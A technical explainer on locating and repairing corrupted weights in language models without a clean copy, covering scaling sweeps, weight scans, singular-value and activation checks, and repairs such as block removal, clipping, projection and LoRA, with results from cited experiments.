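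In practice, dilution could be weaker because attention passes information from the corrupted vectors to other tokens, which spreads the harm. It could also be stronger because routers use experts unequally, and an expert that handles an uncommon subject may process almost none of the test data. Some models also have shared experts that process every token, so damage there is not diluted. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models with both routed and shared experts. In their first few blocks, a fixed rule chooses the routed experts based on the token's identity, so a damaged routed expert there always harms the same part of the vocabulary.

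To undo the dilution, the operator would have to scale a single expert's term, $p_e E_e$, by α and measure the loss only on text routed to that expert. With 128 experts and two values of α, this takes 256 runs per block instead of two.

Scaling can also change the routing, because a small change in the router's input can send a token to different experts. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips*, the last expert chosen typically beat the first one rejected by a margin equivalent to only 5% to 8% more weight. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) studied a different disturbance, compressing the attention data that OLMoE stores while it runs, and attributed about 31% of the damage to changes in routing. Scaling a healthy block in a sweep could therefore raise that block's score by sending many tokens to different experts in later blocks.

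The operator can prevent this by recording the router's scores in the baseline run and reusing them in every scaled run. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips* used the same technique to separate the effects of routing from other effects of compression. Reusing the scores would also hide any harm that a corrupted block does by causing later layers to misroute tokens, so it is worth running the sweep both with and without the reused scores.

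### Designs that replace residual addition

Some models from 2025 and 2026 no longer simply add each block's contribution to a single vector. Karamat and colleagues tested only Llama models, which still do this, so how the sweep would work in newer designs has to be inferred from their equations.

#### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections carry several vectors, or streams, side by side. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four. If $X$ is a matrix with one stream in each row, the scaled update in the notation of *DeepSeek-V4* is

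$$X_{\text{next}} = BX + \alpha\,C\,F(AX).$$

$A$ combines the streams into one input for the sublayer, $C$ distributes the sublayer's output among the streams, and $B$ mixes the existing streams. The model computes all three from the current streams using learned weights. The scaling factor has to multiply $C\,F(AX)$ but not $BX$.

In the original version of hyper-connections, $B$ could be any matrix. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) argues that this destroyed the unchanged path of ordinary residual connections and made training unstable. It therefore requires the entries of $B$ to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. DeepSeek-V4 uses this method, and Motif 3 adapts it. Because the columns add up to 1, mixing doesn't change the total of the streams. Each new total is still the old total plus the contribution, so the sweep should work much as it does in Llama. *Ablate and Rescue*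 (2026) warns that most tools for studying the inside of a model assume a single stream and do not transfer directly, but the sweep needs only a small code change.

The sweep does miss one new kind of damage, which is damage to the weights that produce $B$. Its effects don't pass through the sublayer's contribution, so they remain even at α = 0, whereas α does scale the effects of damage to the weights that produce $A$ or $C$. The constraint on $B$ limits the harm, because a mixing matrix of this kind can send information to the wrong stream but can't greatly amplify it. A very large wrong weight could still cause an overflow while the software computes $B$, and the operator would then have to trace the first undefined value.

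#### Attention over earlier layers

The Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) removes the running total altogether. Each layer (here, an attention or feed-forward sublayer) receives a weighted average of all the earlier outputs,

$$h_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} w_{i\to\ell}\,v_i, \qquad v_0 = \text{embedding}, \quad v_i = F_i(h_i),$$

and chooses the weights $w$ separately for each token. To test layer $k$, the software has to multiply its stored output $v_k$ by α wherever a later layer or the final output reads it. Scaling only what the next layer reads would leave the corruption in all the other averages.

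The design happens to suit the sweep. A layer weights each earlier output by normalising its length and comparing it with a learned vector, so multiplying $v_k$ by 0.6 or 1.4 does not change the weights. At α = 0, the missing output still takes up a share of the weights and makes the average shorter, but the normalisation at the start of the next sublayer cancels the shortening. Damage to a layer's learned vector affects only that layer's input, so scaling the layer's output also tests for this damage. The sweep misses damage to the vector used for the model's final average, because no layer follows that average.

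To save memory, the Kimi Team also propose a version that sums the outputs within groups of layers and applies attention only to the group totals and the current partial total. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with this design, in which each group spans four transformer blocks. Scaling one layer in this design changes both the direction and the length of its group's total, so the attention weights in later layers change too, and the loss reflects both the scaling and the change in weights. Scaling the whole total avoids the change in weights but can only locate the damage to within four blocks.

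## Confirming the suspect block and narrowing the search inside it

A sweep may flag a healthy block. Even when the block is damaged, usually only a few of its weights are wrong, and a block of Llama 3.1 8B has about 218 million. Before changing anything, the operator should look for evidence of damage that does not depend on the sweep, and narrow the search to part of the block. Both steps can be done without a clean copy of the model.

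### Testing attention and the MLP separately

The quickest way to halve the problem is to give the two sublayers their own scaling factors:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \alpha_A\,\mathrm{ATTN}(h) + \alpha_M\,\mathrm{MLP}\big(h + \alpha_A\,\mathrm{ATTN}(h)\big).$$

The operator sweeps $\alpha_A$ with $\alpha_M$ fixed at 1, then sweeps $\alpha_M$ with $\alpha_A$ fixed at 1. For a single block, this takes 16 passes with eight values of α, or four passes with two values. Under the earlier speed assumptions, 16 passes take less than two minutes.

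The two results also help check the code. By the chain rule, the slope for scaling both sublayers together is $g_A + g_M$, so the signed differences $D$ for attention and the MLP should add up to roughly the block's $D$, provided that the first sweep also scaled each sublayer's output separately. A large discrepancy suggests a bug, or that the changes in α were too big for the approximation to hold.

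The attention output feeds the MLP, which complicates the comparison. A damaged attention weight puts an error into the residual vector, and the MLP turns that error into a second one of its own. Weakening the MLP reduces the second error, so both sublayers may look corrupted. Switching them off one at a time should settle most cases:

| | Damage in attention | Damage in the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention switched off | The whole error disappears | The error remains, perhaps with a different size |
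| MLP switched off | The direct error remains | The whole error disappears |

Nobody appears to have tested a sublayer sweep on damaged models, but one experiment suggests that the operator should check both sublayers even after finding a fault in one. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, corrupted one attention head and several parts of the MLPs in each of five small language models. Average accuracy on a word-completion task fell from 71.9% to 24.9%. A repair method that could change only MLP weights raised it to 25.3%.

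### From a sublayer to a single weight

If the MLP is at fault, its structure allows a much finer search. The MLP in a Llama model has three matrices, and its output is a sum over hidden units:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j, \qquad a_j(x) = s(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x).$$

Here $g_j$ and $u_j$ are row $j$ of the first two matrices, $d_j$ is column $j$ of the output matrix, and $s$ is a simple nonlinear function. A single wrong weight in any of the three matrices affects exactly one term of this sum. Setting that unit's $a_j$ to zero removes the whole error and very little else.

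Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units in each MLP, and the operator can find the bad one by repeated halving. They switch off the first half of the units and measure the loss, then do the same with the second half. The half whose removal gives the lower loss should contain the fault, so they split that half again. After 14 rounds of two passes each, one unit is left, with 12,288 of the MLP's 176 million weights.

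A similar search over the components of the MLP's output shows which matrix is damaged. A wrong weight in the output matrix changes only one of the 4,096 components, whereas a wrong weight in either of the other matrices changes $a_j$ and therefore all of them. If only one component is affected, another 12 rounds of halving will find it, and the wrong weight is in that component's row and column $j$ of the output matrix.

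This search follows from the equation, but no published work has tested it. It should work best for one severe fault. If the fault is mild, switching off half an MLP may do more harm than the fault does, so the half whose removal gives the lower loss may not be the faulty one. If the damage extends over many units, switching off either half alone will not restore the model. For mild faults, an operator who can run a backward pass has a better option, because one pass gives the slope for every unit, which is the average of $a_j\,\partial\text{Loss}/\partial a_j$.

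An attention layer's output is also a sum, with one term for each head, so the operator can scale or switch off heads individually. Where several heads share key and value weights, a fault in the shared weights should show up in all of those heads.

### Scanning the weights

A weight scan usually measures the norm of each row and column in a matrix, and the ratio of the matrix's largest magnitude to its median magnitude. Normal ranges vary by kind of matrix, so it is fairest to compare each matrix with the corresponding one in other blocks.

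Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, used a language model for such a search. They took Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, and overwrote eight neighbouring rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 with random noise that had 200 times the matrix's normal spread. The damaged copy got all 64 of its initial practice problems wrong.

An undamaged Qwen3.5-27B then investigated the copy. The researchers told it only that some values were corrupted, as might happen in a hardware fault. It could run code on the copy's weights and request up to 20 runs of the copy. The tools returned weights only from the damaged copy. Nothing blocked access to other files, but a check of the code found no attempt to open the original weights.

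The investigating model first attributed the corruption to the earliest layers because activations grew from about 0.5 in the first layer to 225 in the last. Its edits there did not help. It then calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median for each MLP and linear-attention output matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30's MLP matrix and no more than 162.3 in any other. The model correctly identified that matrix as the corrupted one, and capping its large values restored most of the copy's accuracy.

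This is a single session with a very conspicuous fault, and the investigator was undamaged. An operator whose only model is broken would need a different model or a script, and a script would probably have been enough here. When the 9B model in the same family investigated its own damaged copy, its code printed the spread of every MLP output matrix. The spread was 0.0985 for the damaged matrix and at most 0.0124 for the others, but the model did not mention the difference. Sorting the matrices by spread would have put the damaged matrix at the top. Li and colleagues also note that the study did not compare the language model with a script built for the job.

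Their own script for vision models takes the logarithm of each row's norm and flags rows with a robust z-score above 6. It had to skip some models' prediction layers because removing the unusual rows there harmed healthy models. An unusual row therefore justifies another test but doesn't prove damage. Four of their AI agents also misread ordinary features of the released weights and reported faults that did not exist, such as a noisy final classifier.

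### What a scan can and cannot see

Fan and colleagues chose noise of 200 times the normal spread because weaker noise did not break the model. They tried three strengths on 24 easy problems, with four answers to each. The healthy model got 69.8% of the answers right, and the damaged versions got 70.8% at 20 times the spread, 66.7% at 60 times and 0% at 200 times. A sweep would have little effect to detect at the two lower strengths.

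A scan could still find both. If we scale down the ratio of 1,397, the largest weight would be about 420 times the median at the middle strength and 140 times at the lowest. A ratio of 140 is within the range of the model's healthy matrices, so the ratio alone would miss the corruption at that strength. But the eight rows would still have norms about 20 times larger than normal, so it makes sense to check row norms as well.

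Single flipped bits are much harder to see. Suppose a bfloat16 matrix has the same typical values as the one in this experiment, with a median magnitude of 0.0072 and 17,408 weights in each row. Flipping one bit of a weight of 0.02 has these effects:

| Bit that flips | New value | Size relative to the median | Change in the row's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁶ | about 10³⁹ | Enormous |
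| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.32 | 44 | +2.4% |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | −0.01% |
| Sign | −0.02 | 2.8 | None |

Only the first flip stands out. It is also the flip that can make a sweep fail, so the two methods complement each other in this format.

No measure of size can detect a sign flip. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) found that random sign flips usually do little, but a few chosen ones can ruin a model. Normal size measurements therefore do not rule out serious sign damage. Reversing the sign of a whole layer is easier to detect if the network stores activation averages. The agents in Li and colleagues' study found this fault because the measured average was the negative of the stored one, while the variance matched.

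The earlier int8 flip from 0.02 to −0.492 leaves a weight no larger in magnitude than the biggest healthy one in its matrix. The search over hidden units makes the scan more useful here by narrowing it to one column. Most of the column's 4,096 weights are near 0.02 in size, so −0.492 may well be the largest by far.

A fault can also enlarge a whole matrix evenly. Bolla and colleagues' compound damage included multiplying MLP matrices by factors of about 2.5 to 3.2. Even scaling leaves the ratio of largest to median unchanged, and no row stands out from its neighbours, so the operator would have to compare the matrix's overall norm with those of matrices in other blocks.

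### Activation contrast and singular values

When damage changes many weights slightly in a coordinated way, each row and column may look normal on its own. Bolla and colleagues studied this kind of fault. In their main experiments, they pushed 64 columns of the MLP output matrix in each of two layers along the same line. A language model then investigated the damage using summaries of the damaged network's weights and activations, without comparing them with the original.

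One of its tools, which we can call activation contrast, looks for layers that write something unusual at the point where the model has to answer. For each of eight prompts, the software takes the MLP's output at the answer position and subtracts its average output over the earlier tokens. It averages these differences over the prompts and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction $u$. It then measures how strongly a set $S$ of $K$ columns points along $u$, compared with the typical length of a column:

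$$R = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{j \in S} (w_j \cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{K}\;\operatorname{median}_j \lVert w_j \rVert}.$$

Layers with a high $R$ are suspect, but a healthy layer may also write strongly at the answer position, because the model has to produce its answer there. Bolla and colleagues warn that a large contrast does not by itself identify a fault.

The other tool needs no test inputs. It uses singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Suppose the damage adds a vector of length $n$, the length of a typical column, to each of 64 columns, all along the same line. If the added vector is at right angles to the original column, the column becomes only 41% longer, which might not look unusual. But together the changes have a singular value of $\sqrt{64}\,n = 8n$. The largest singular value of a random 4,096 by 14,336 matrix with columns of that length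 is about $2.9n$, so the damage would stand out. The margin is smaller in trained matrices, which already have some large singular values.

Singular values are almost useless for finding a single flipped bit. The int8 flip from 0.02 to −0.492 changes the weight matrix by a matrix whose largest singular value is 0.512, while a random matrix of the same size with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a largest singular value of about 3.7.

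Bolla and colleagues mainly report how well the repaired models performed, and give less evidence about how often these tools find the right layer. In the compound-damage experiment, the language model identified the damaged locations in all 15 cases (five models, each with three random versions of the fault). This is encouraging, but a setup message could reveal the type of fault, and a script choosing from the same repairs reached the same final accuracy.

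Other cases from the study show that repairing a model takes more than finding a damaged layer. One model had four damaged layers, but the first repair attempt changed only two and got 12 of 64 test items right. After feedback, the language model chose an edit covering four layers, which got 49 right. In Pythia-70M, a repair based on singular values targeted the correct pair of layers but still scored zero, because it also needed the right direction and columns.

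### Regularities left by training

Training sometimes leaves a pattern in the weights that the operator can check without a clean copy. In one example, Li and colleagues added 6 to an object detector's bias for "background", a constant in the final layer that raises the score of that class. Two of the three AI agents that investigated noticed that the biases should add up to about zero. They found a total of 6.03, nearly all of it in the background entry, and subtracted it.

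The reason is a property of cross-entropy loss. If the model gives class $k$ a probability $p_k$ and the correct class is $y$, the derivative with respect to that class's bias $\beta_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial \beta_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1, so these derivatives add up to zero. Ordinary gradient descent changes each bias in proportion to its derivative, which means that the total never changes. Weight decay can only shrink it. Biases that start near zero should therefore still add up to about zero after training, and a large total reveals the error.

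This check does not work well for language models. Many have no output biases, and developers usually train them with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The derivatives of the loss with respect to their biases are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent changes the biases by +0.03, −0.02 and −0.01, which add up to zero. Adam's first step changes them by about +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, which add up to −0.1.

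A more general approach is to compare similar parts of a network. The agents found reversed convolution kernels without a BatchNorm reference by measuring the size of the weights at each kernel position and comparing the results across the network's stages. In later tests, agents recognised kernels that had shifted by one position because the pattern of weight sizes was off-centre. They also noticed that most of the weights in one normalisation layer were negative, and so found that its weights and biases had been swapped.

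The last check may also be useful for transformers, since their normalisation weights are usually positive. The kernel checks have no direct equivalent there, because the rows of a transformer matrix have no natural order. All of these checks detect conversion bugs better than they detect single flipped bits, which hardly affect an average.

### Debugging tools that start from failing tests

Software engineers have built tools that locate faults in a neural network using examples it gets wrong. Their methods resemble the sweep, but most of the faults they target are mistakes in design or training, not changes to stored weights.

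The 2023 tool deepmufl makes small changes to one layer at a time and ranks the layers by how those changes affect passing and failing tests. The sweep works similarly, but its only change is scaling, and it uses the loss instead of test results. Deepmufl ranked the faulty layer first for 53 of 109 bugs (49%). A method that changes layers can therefore miss about half the faults in a broad collection, but this result doesn't predict how well the sweep would do, because a bad design choice affects a network very differently from a corrupted weight.

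SHARPEN, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, narrows the search from layers to individual neurons. It uses Deep SHAP, a method for estimating how much each activation contributed to an output. A layer's score is the average difference between these contributions in a faulty model and a clean one:

$$C(\ell) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big|S_k^{\text{faulty}} - S_k^{\text{clean}}\big|,$$

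where $M$ is the number of activations in the layer. The tool picks the layers with the highest scores, then ranks the neurons inside them by the same difference.

The published algorithm therefore requires a clean model, and anyone who has one can compare the weights directly. An operator without one could try comparing contributions on questions the damaged model gets right with those on questions it gets wrong. This might work for a mild fault, but a model with an accuracy of 3.2% gets only about eight of 256 questions right, too few for a useful comparison.

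Ranking layers by the size of the difference can also be misleading. In Sun and colleagues' example, an image classifier with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that forces a particular answer), the final two fully connected layers scored highest, but their scores may reflect errors passed on from earlier layers. The example doesn't show whether they do, because the researchers created the backdoor through further training, which can change weights throughout the network.

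### Combining the sweep and the scan

Agreement between a sweep and a scan is stronger evidence than either result alone. If the two were unrelated, there would be only about a 3% chance in a 32-block model that the most abnormal matrix was in the block the sweep flagged. The real chance of false agreement is probably higher, because the first block of a healthy model may have both unusual weights and an unusually large effect on the loss.

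When the results disagree, the operator can test the suspicious weights directly by capping or zeroing them in a temporary copy and measuring the loss on the same questions. A clear fall in the loss supports the scan's result, and the operator should then repeat the measurement on a second dataset. If the loss does not change, the weights may be harmless, or another fault may be hiding their effect.

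| Sweep | Scan | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a block, and weakening it lowers the loss | Abnormal weights in the same sublayer | Damage in that sublayer | Test those weights in a temporary copy |
| Flags a block, and weakening it lowers the loss | Nothing unusual | An int8 error, a sign flip or a moderate exponent error, or a healthy block that handles the test data badly | Repeat on familiar text, then search the hidden units or heads |
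| Flags a block, but weakening it raises the loss | Nothing unusual | A healthy block that the model depends on | Leave it alone |
| Flags one block | Abnormal weights in another block or the output matrix | Two faults, or an error elsewhere that affects the flagged block's score | Test each suspect separately, then both together |
| Flags no block | Abnormal weights | Harmless damage, a healthy outlier, or a fault outside the blocks | Test those weights on broader data |
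| Loss undefined or identical in every run | An enormous or undefined value | A flipped top exponent bit | Trace the first abnormal layer output |
| Flags no block | Nothing unusual | No damage, or damage that neither method can detect | Run the model on another machine and use a longer test |

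## Repairing the model without the original weights

An operator who has located the damage but has no clean copy must decide how much of the working model to sacrifice to remove the fault. Switching off a whole block requires no further diagnosis, but also removes everything the block did. Smaller repairs preserve more of the model but require more precise knowledge of the fault.

| Repair | What the model loses along with the fault | Fault in the published tests | Recovery |
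|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the block | Everything the block did | One flipped bit in a Llama model | 83% and 80%, or 72% and 70% above guessing |
| Weaken the block | Part of what the block did, while part of the fault remains | None | Not measured |
| Zero the damaged rows | A few components of one matrix's output | Eight rows of noise in vision models | 94% to 100% |
| Clip extreme weights | The size of any healthy weight above the limit | Eight rows of noise in a language model | 56%, or 94% with only the damaged matrix clipped |
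| Project out a direction | Whatever the healthy weights wrote in that direction | 64 altered columns in each of two layers | 0% to 100% |
| Fine-tune | Abilities that the training examples do not cover | Several kinds | From far below 0% to above 100% |

Recovery is the share of the lost score that a repair restores. The studies used different faults, models and tests, so the values in the last column can't be used to rank the repairs.

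### Switching off the block

The simplest repair is to leave α at 0 for the damaged block. This changes no weights and is easy to reverse. Karamat and colleagues tried it on both Llama models and measured accuracy on MMLU:

| | Healthy | After the flip | Block switched off | Published recovery | Recovery above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% | 82.7% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% | 80.0% | 70% |

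The published figures count every point above the damaged model's score. But guessing scores 25% on MMLU, as long as the model always gives a letter. Nearly half of the smaller model's gain could have come from giving valid answers again. Measured from the guessing level, its recovery is

$$\frac{51 - 25}{61 - 25} = 72\%,$$

and the same calculation gives 70% for the larger model.

Neither version of the figure shows how well the repair removes the fault. Measuring that requires a control, the healthy model with the same block removed. This control should compute the same thing as the repaired model and so also score 51%, which would mean that the ten lost points come from removing the block and that nothing remains of the fault. A higher score would mean that something else is damaged, or that the code does not switch the block off properly.

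Switching off each of the healthy 3B model's 28 blocks in turn would show what score this repair can reach for a fault in each block, without needing any damaged models. Karamat and colleagues report one repaired score for each model but don't say which block was damaged. They justify the repair by citing evidence that removing selected blocks barely changes a language model's accuracy. But pruning researchers select the blocks a model needs least, while a fault can hit any block. Accuracy would drop much more if the fault were in the first block and the model could not work without it.

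If separate tests of the two sublayers show that only the MLP is damaged, the operator can switch off the MLP and keep the attention sublayer. Nobody has measured how many of the ten points this would save.

### Weakening the block

Scaling the block's residual contribution by an α between 0 and 1 keeps the same fraction of its useful output and its error. Karamat and colleagues describe this option but report results only for α = 0.

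The slope $g$ and curvature $c$ from the sweep give a rough idea of when switching the block off helps. If the loss follows the same parabola down to α = 0, switching the block off changes the loss by $\tfrac12 c - g$. The lowest loss is at $\alpha = 1 - g/c$, if that lies between 0 and 1.

For the invented corrupted block from earlier, with $g = 1.5$ and $c = 2$, the best setting is α = 0.25, which lowers the loss by 0.56. Switching the block off is nearly as good, lowering the loss by 0.50. With a milder fault, where $g = 0.3$ and $c$ is still 2, switching the block off raises the loss by 0.7, and the best setting, α = 0.85, lowers it by only 0.02. Weakening a block is a cautious repair for a mild fault, but it may achieve very little. The parabola is unreliable far from α = 1, so the operator should measure the loss at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 as well as at the values from the sweep.

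When a fault is mild, switching off the damaged layer's residual branch may recover little of the lost score. Li and colleagues shuffled the input channels of one layer in a segmentation model, which lowered the model's score by at most seven points. Two of their three AI agents found the layer but could not work out the right channel order, so they switched off its residual branch, which recovered 27% and 29% of the lost score. The third agent worked out the order and recovered all of the lost score.

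### Zeroing rows and single weights

If a scan has narrowed the damage to a few rows of a matrix, the operator can set those rows to zero. Each row of an MLP output matrix produces one component of the block's contribution. Zeroing the row removes what this MLP adds to that component, while the skip connection still carries what earlier blocks added to it.

The script mentioned earlier recovered 94% to 100% of the lost score in Li and colleagues' noise-damaged vision models this way. In the convolutional classifier and the segmentation model, the script also re-estimated the BatchNorm statistics, which may account for part of the recovery. The Vision Transformer has no such statistics, and the best combination of scripts still recovered 96% of that model's lost score.

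When only one bit has flipped, zeroing a whole row needlessly removes intact weights. In the int8 example where 0.02 became −0.492, setting that one weight to zero reduces its error from 0.512 to 0.02. An operator who has found the hidden unit but not the weight can switch off the unit, which is a tiny part of the MLP. Even a removal this small can do serious harm if the flip hit one of the super weights that some models depend on.

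### Clipping extreme weights

Clipping reduces every weight above a limit to that limit. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the undamaged language model that investigated its damaged copy chose a limit of 15 times each matrix's median magnitude. It clipped the noisy matrix, but also 19 healthy matrices that it wrongly suspected. The researchers then tested the two parts of the repair separately on 200 new mathematics problems:

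| Matrices clipped | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (damaged copy) | 0% |
| The damaged matrix and 19 healthy ones | 33.0% |
| The damaged matrix only | 55.0% |
| The 19 healthy ones only | 0.5% |
| Undamaged model, for comparison | 58.5% |

Clipping the healthy matrices lowered the score by 22 percentage points, although the whole repair changed only 0.013% of the weights in the 20 matrices, so a few large weights can evidently matter a lot. A stricter limit did more harm. When the investigating model clipped the damaged matrix and layer 0 at five times the median, the share of answers that ran out of tokens rose from 37.5% to 81.2%.

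Clipping only the damaged matrix made the copy nearly as good as the undamaged model. The copy solved 15 problems that the undamaged model missed, and the undamaged model solved 22 that the copy missed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The repair also improved performance on tasks that were not used to choose it. On six image benchmarks, the full 20-matrix repair raised average accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy. On one benchmark, where the model has to click on the right part of a screen, the damaged copy got none of 100 screens right, the repaired copy got 89 and the undamaged model got 93.

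Clipping repaired the model without restoring the original weights. The eight damaged rows had a combined norm of 3.85 before the damage, 825 after it and 39.7 after the repair, and the repaired values had no correlation with the originals. The rows still contained noise about ten times larger than the healthy weights. Fan and colleagues had already found that noise of 20 times the normal spread in these rows did no noticeable harm, so clipping only had to shrink the noise to a harmless level. Setting the rows to zero would have left them closer to the originals, at a distance of 3.85 instead of 39.9, and might have worked at least as well, but they did not test it.

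Clipping is a poor remedy for a bit flip in an int8 weight. If the matrix's median magnitude is 0.02, clipping at 15 times the median changes a corrupted weight of −0.492 to −0.3, which is still badly wrong. It also shrinks any healthy weight whose magnitude is above 0.3.

### Projecting out a direction

Coordinated damage to many columns can leave each one a fairly normal size, so zeroing or clipping would miss the fault or destroy too much. Projection removes only the part of each suspect column $w_j$ that points along the harmful direction $u$, a vector of length 1:

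$$w_j \;\rightarrow\; w_j - (u \cdot w_j)\,u.$$

Bolla and colleagues tested this on models with 64 altered columns in each of two layers. They estimated $u$ either from activation contrast or from singular values. These are the average scores on the word-completion task for the three models that generate text, over three versions of the fault:

| Model | Healthy | Damaged | Projection from activations | Projection from singular values |
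|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 75.0% | 2.1% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 70.3% | 0% | 66.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.6% | 0% | 54.2% | 76.6% |

Neither way of estimating the direction was always better. Qwen's average of 54.2% includes one version of the fault where the model repaired with the activation method solved only 6 of 64 items. Using singular values on the same two layers raised this to 49. An operator should therefore try both directions and compare the results.

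Projection can restore a model's behaviour without restoring its weights. Bolla and colleagues illustrate this with a column of two numbers. If the original column is (1, 2) and the damage adds (3, 0), the stored column is (4, 2). Projecting out the horizontal direction gives (0, 2), which removes the original 1 along with the harmful 3. If the test questions do not depend on that 1, the score returns to normal and the missing 1 goes unnoticed.

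The remaining error is the distance between the repaired and original weights, divided by the size of the damage, so it is 0 for a perfect restoration and 1 for an unrepaired model. Projection from activations left an error of 0.07 in SmolLM2 and Pythia, and 0.35 in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. A repaired model that scores well on one test may still behave differently from the original in other ways, so the operator should treat it as a new model.

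### Recovering the original values

Some faults rearrange the weights without destroying them, and reversing the rearrangement restores the model exactly. For example, a transposed matrix can be transposed again, and two exchanged blocks can be swapped back. Li and colleagues found that such faults were harder to diagnose than to repair. Over all their experiments, the AI agent repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where it diagnosed the fault correctly, and in none of the 13 where its diagnosis was wrong. Faults that erase information cannot be reversed this way. When the researchers reset some of a detector's BatchNorm statistics, the agents identified the problem every time but recovered only 59% to 72% of the lost score, because the original statistics came from training images that the agents did not have.

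A single flipped bit is also reversible if the operator knows which weight it hit. An int8 weight has only eight bits, so there are only eight possible originals. The damaged weight of −0.492 is stored as −123, and flipping each bit in turn gives these candidates:

$$5,\ -59,\ -91,\ -107,\ -115,\ -127,\ -121,\ -124.$$

With a step of 0.004, the first candidate is 0.02 and the others lie between −0.236 and −0.508. Only the first has a typical size for this matrix, and it is the correct value. When several candidates look plausible, the operator can measure the loss with each one. If the losses are nearly equal, the choice matters little. Nobody appears to have tested this repair. It requires finding the exact weight, and it becomes impractical if a memory fault has changed dozens of weights.

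### Fine-tuning

An operator can fine-tune the model without locating the fault, because training can adjust the rest of the network to compensate for it. However, fine-tuning on a small training set may change the model much more than the fault did.

Bolla and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the stored weights alone and trains a small correction to them, with 32 examples of the completion task. They compared this with a projection chosen by a language model, and with the same projection followed by LoRA. The perplexity in brackets comes from 32 unrelated technical sentences, and lower is better:

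| Model | Healthy | Projection | LoRA on the damaged model | Projection, then LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 75.0% (66) | 74.5% (66) | 87.0% (184) | 95.3% (68) |
| Pythia-70M | 70.3% (194) | 65.6% (202) | 0% (140 million) | 71.4% (343) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.6% (21) | 76.6% (21) | 89.6% (47) | 100% (22) |

Fine-tuning with LoRA alone made two of the damaged models better at the task than they were before the damage, but more than doubled their perplexity on other text. An operator who checked only the task score would think the repair had succeeded. Removing the fault first gave better scores and much less damage elsewhere, so it is safer to fine-tune after removing the fault than to rely on fine-tuning alone.

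These methods can also harm a model that was never damaged, which matters because the sweep sometimes flags healthy blocks. Li and colleagues applied several general remedies to healthy vision models:

| Task | Remedy | Points lost by healthy models |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fine-tuning all weights | 1.9 to 13 |
| Segmentation | Fine-tuning all weights, re-estimating BatchNorm statistics, or training for more confident predictions | 0.4 to 7 |
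| Object detection | Re-estimating BatchNorm statistics | About 26 |

Fine-tuning also worked badly on mildly damaged models. On a Vision Transformer with some shuffled channels, the median recovery was −505%, meaning that fine-tuning left the model about six times as far below its healthy score as the fault had.

Projection did less harm to healthy models, but it was not always safe. Bolla and colleagues applied it to three undamaged language models, using 16 validation prompts to choose its strength, which could be zero (no edit). They did this with three different selections of prompts. Out of 96 test prompts, Qwen2.5 gained one or two correct answers and SmolLM2 lost one or none. Pythia fell from 10 correct answers to 8, 5 and 5. The edits that made Pythia worse had been chosen for their results on the validation prompts, so a harmful repair can look good when tested on only a few prompts.

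### Testing a repair before accepting it

The operator should test a repair on questions that the sweep did not use. The operator has already used the sweep's questions to choose the suspect block, and perhaps the value of α, so they will tend to make the repair look better than it is. Each candidate repair should start from the same damaged file, as in Bolla and colleagues' experiments, so that failed edits don't accumulate.

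One of Li and colleagues' scripts accepted an edit only if the score rose by at least one point on each half of a pool of 200 labelled images. The script left all six healthy models in that comparison unchanged.

Requiring a gain on two separate sets of questions helps because a useless edit can look good on one by chance. Suppose that an edit changes whether 20 of 256 answers are correct, and that each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The chance that at least 12 of the 20 help, for a net gain of 1.6 points or more, is 25%. The chance of that on two separate sets of 256 questions is only 6%. But if the operator tries ten such edits, the chance that at least one passes both tests is nearly 50%. After trying many repairs, the operator should check the best one on a third set.

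The test should also cover abilities that the sweep did not measure. Karamat and colleagues used MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, both to find the fault and to judge the repair. A model can predict a single token correctly and still write unusable text. After projection and LoRA, one of Bolla and colleagues' models predicted the first token of the answer correctly 81% of the time, but only 7 of its 64 completions were acceptable because most were repetitive.

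The choice of test questions can also hide damage. The fault in BERT lowered its score on the main test only from 65.6% to 65.1%, but on a second test, with the same subjects but different wording and distracting details, the score fell from 53.1% to 13.0%. For a language model, reasonable checks would include the loss on ordinary text, some long answers, arithmetic, code, every language the service supports, and requests the model should refuse. An operator who doesn't know the healthy scores can use the developer's published results as a rough target.

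### When to withdraw the model

A repaired model can keep a service running while the operator looks for a clean copy, if an occasional bad answer does little harm. The operator should withdraw the model if no repair passes the tests, if users rely on it for decisions where an unnoticed error could injure someone, or if the faults keep coming back. Defective memory will keep damaging the weights, so the model needs different hardware before any repair is worthwhile.

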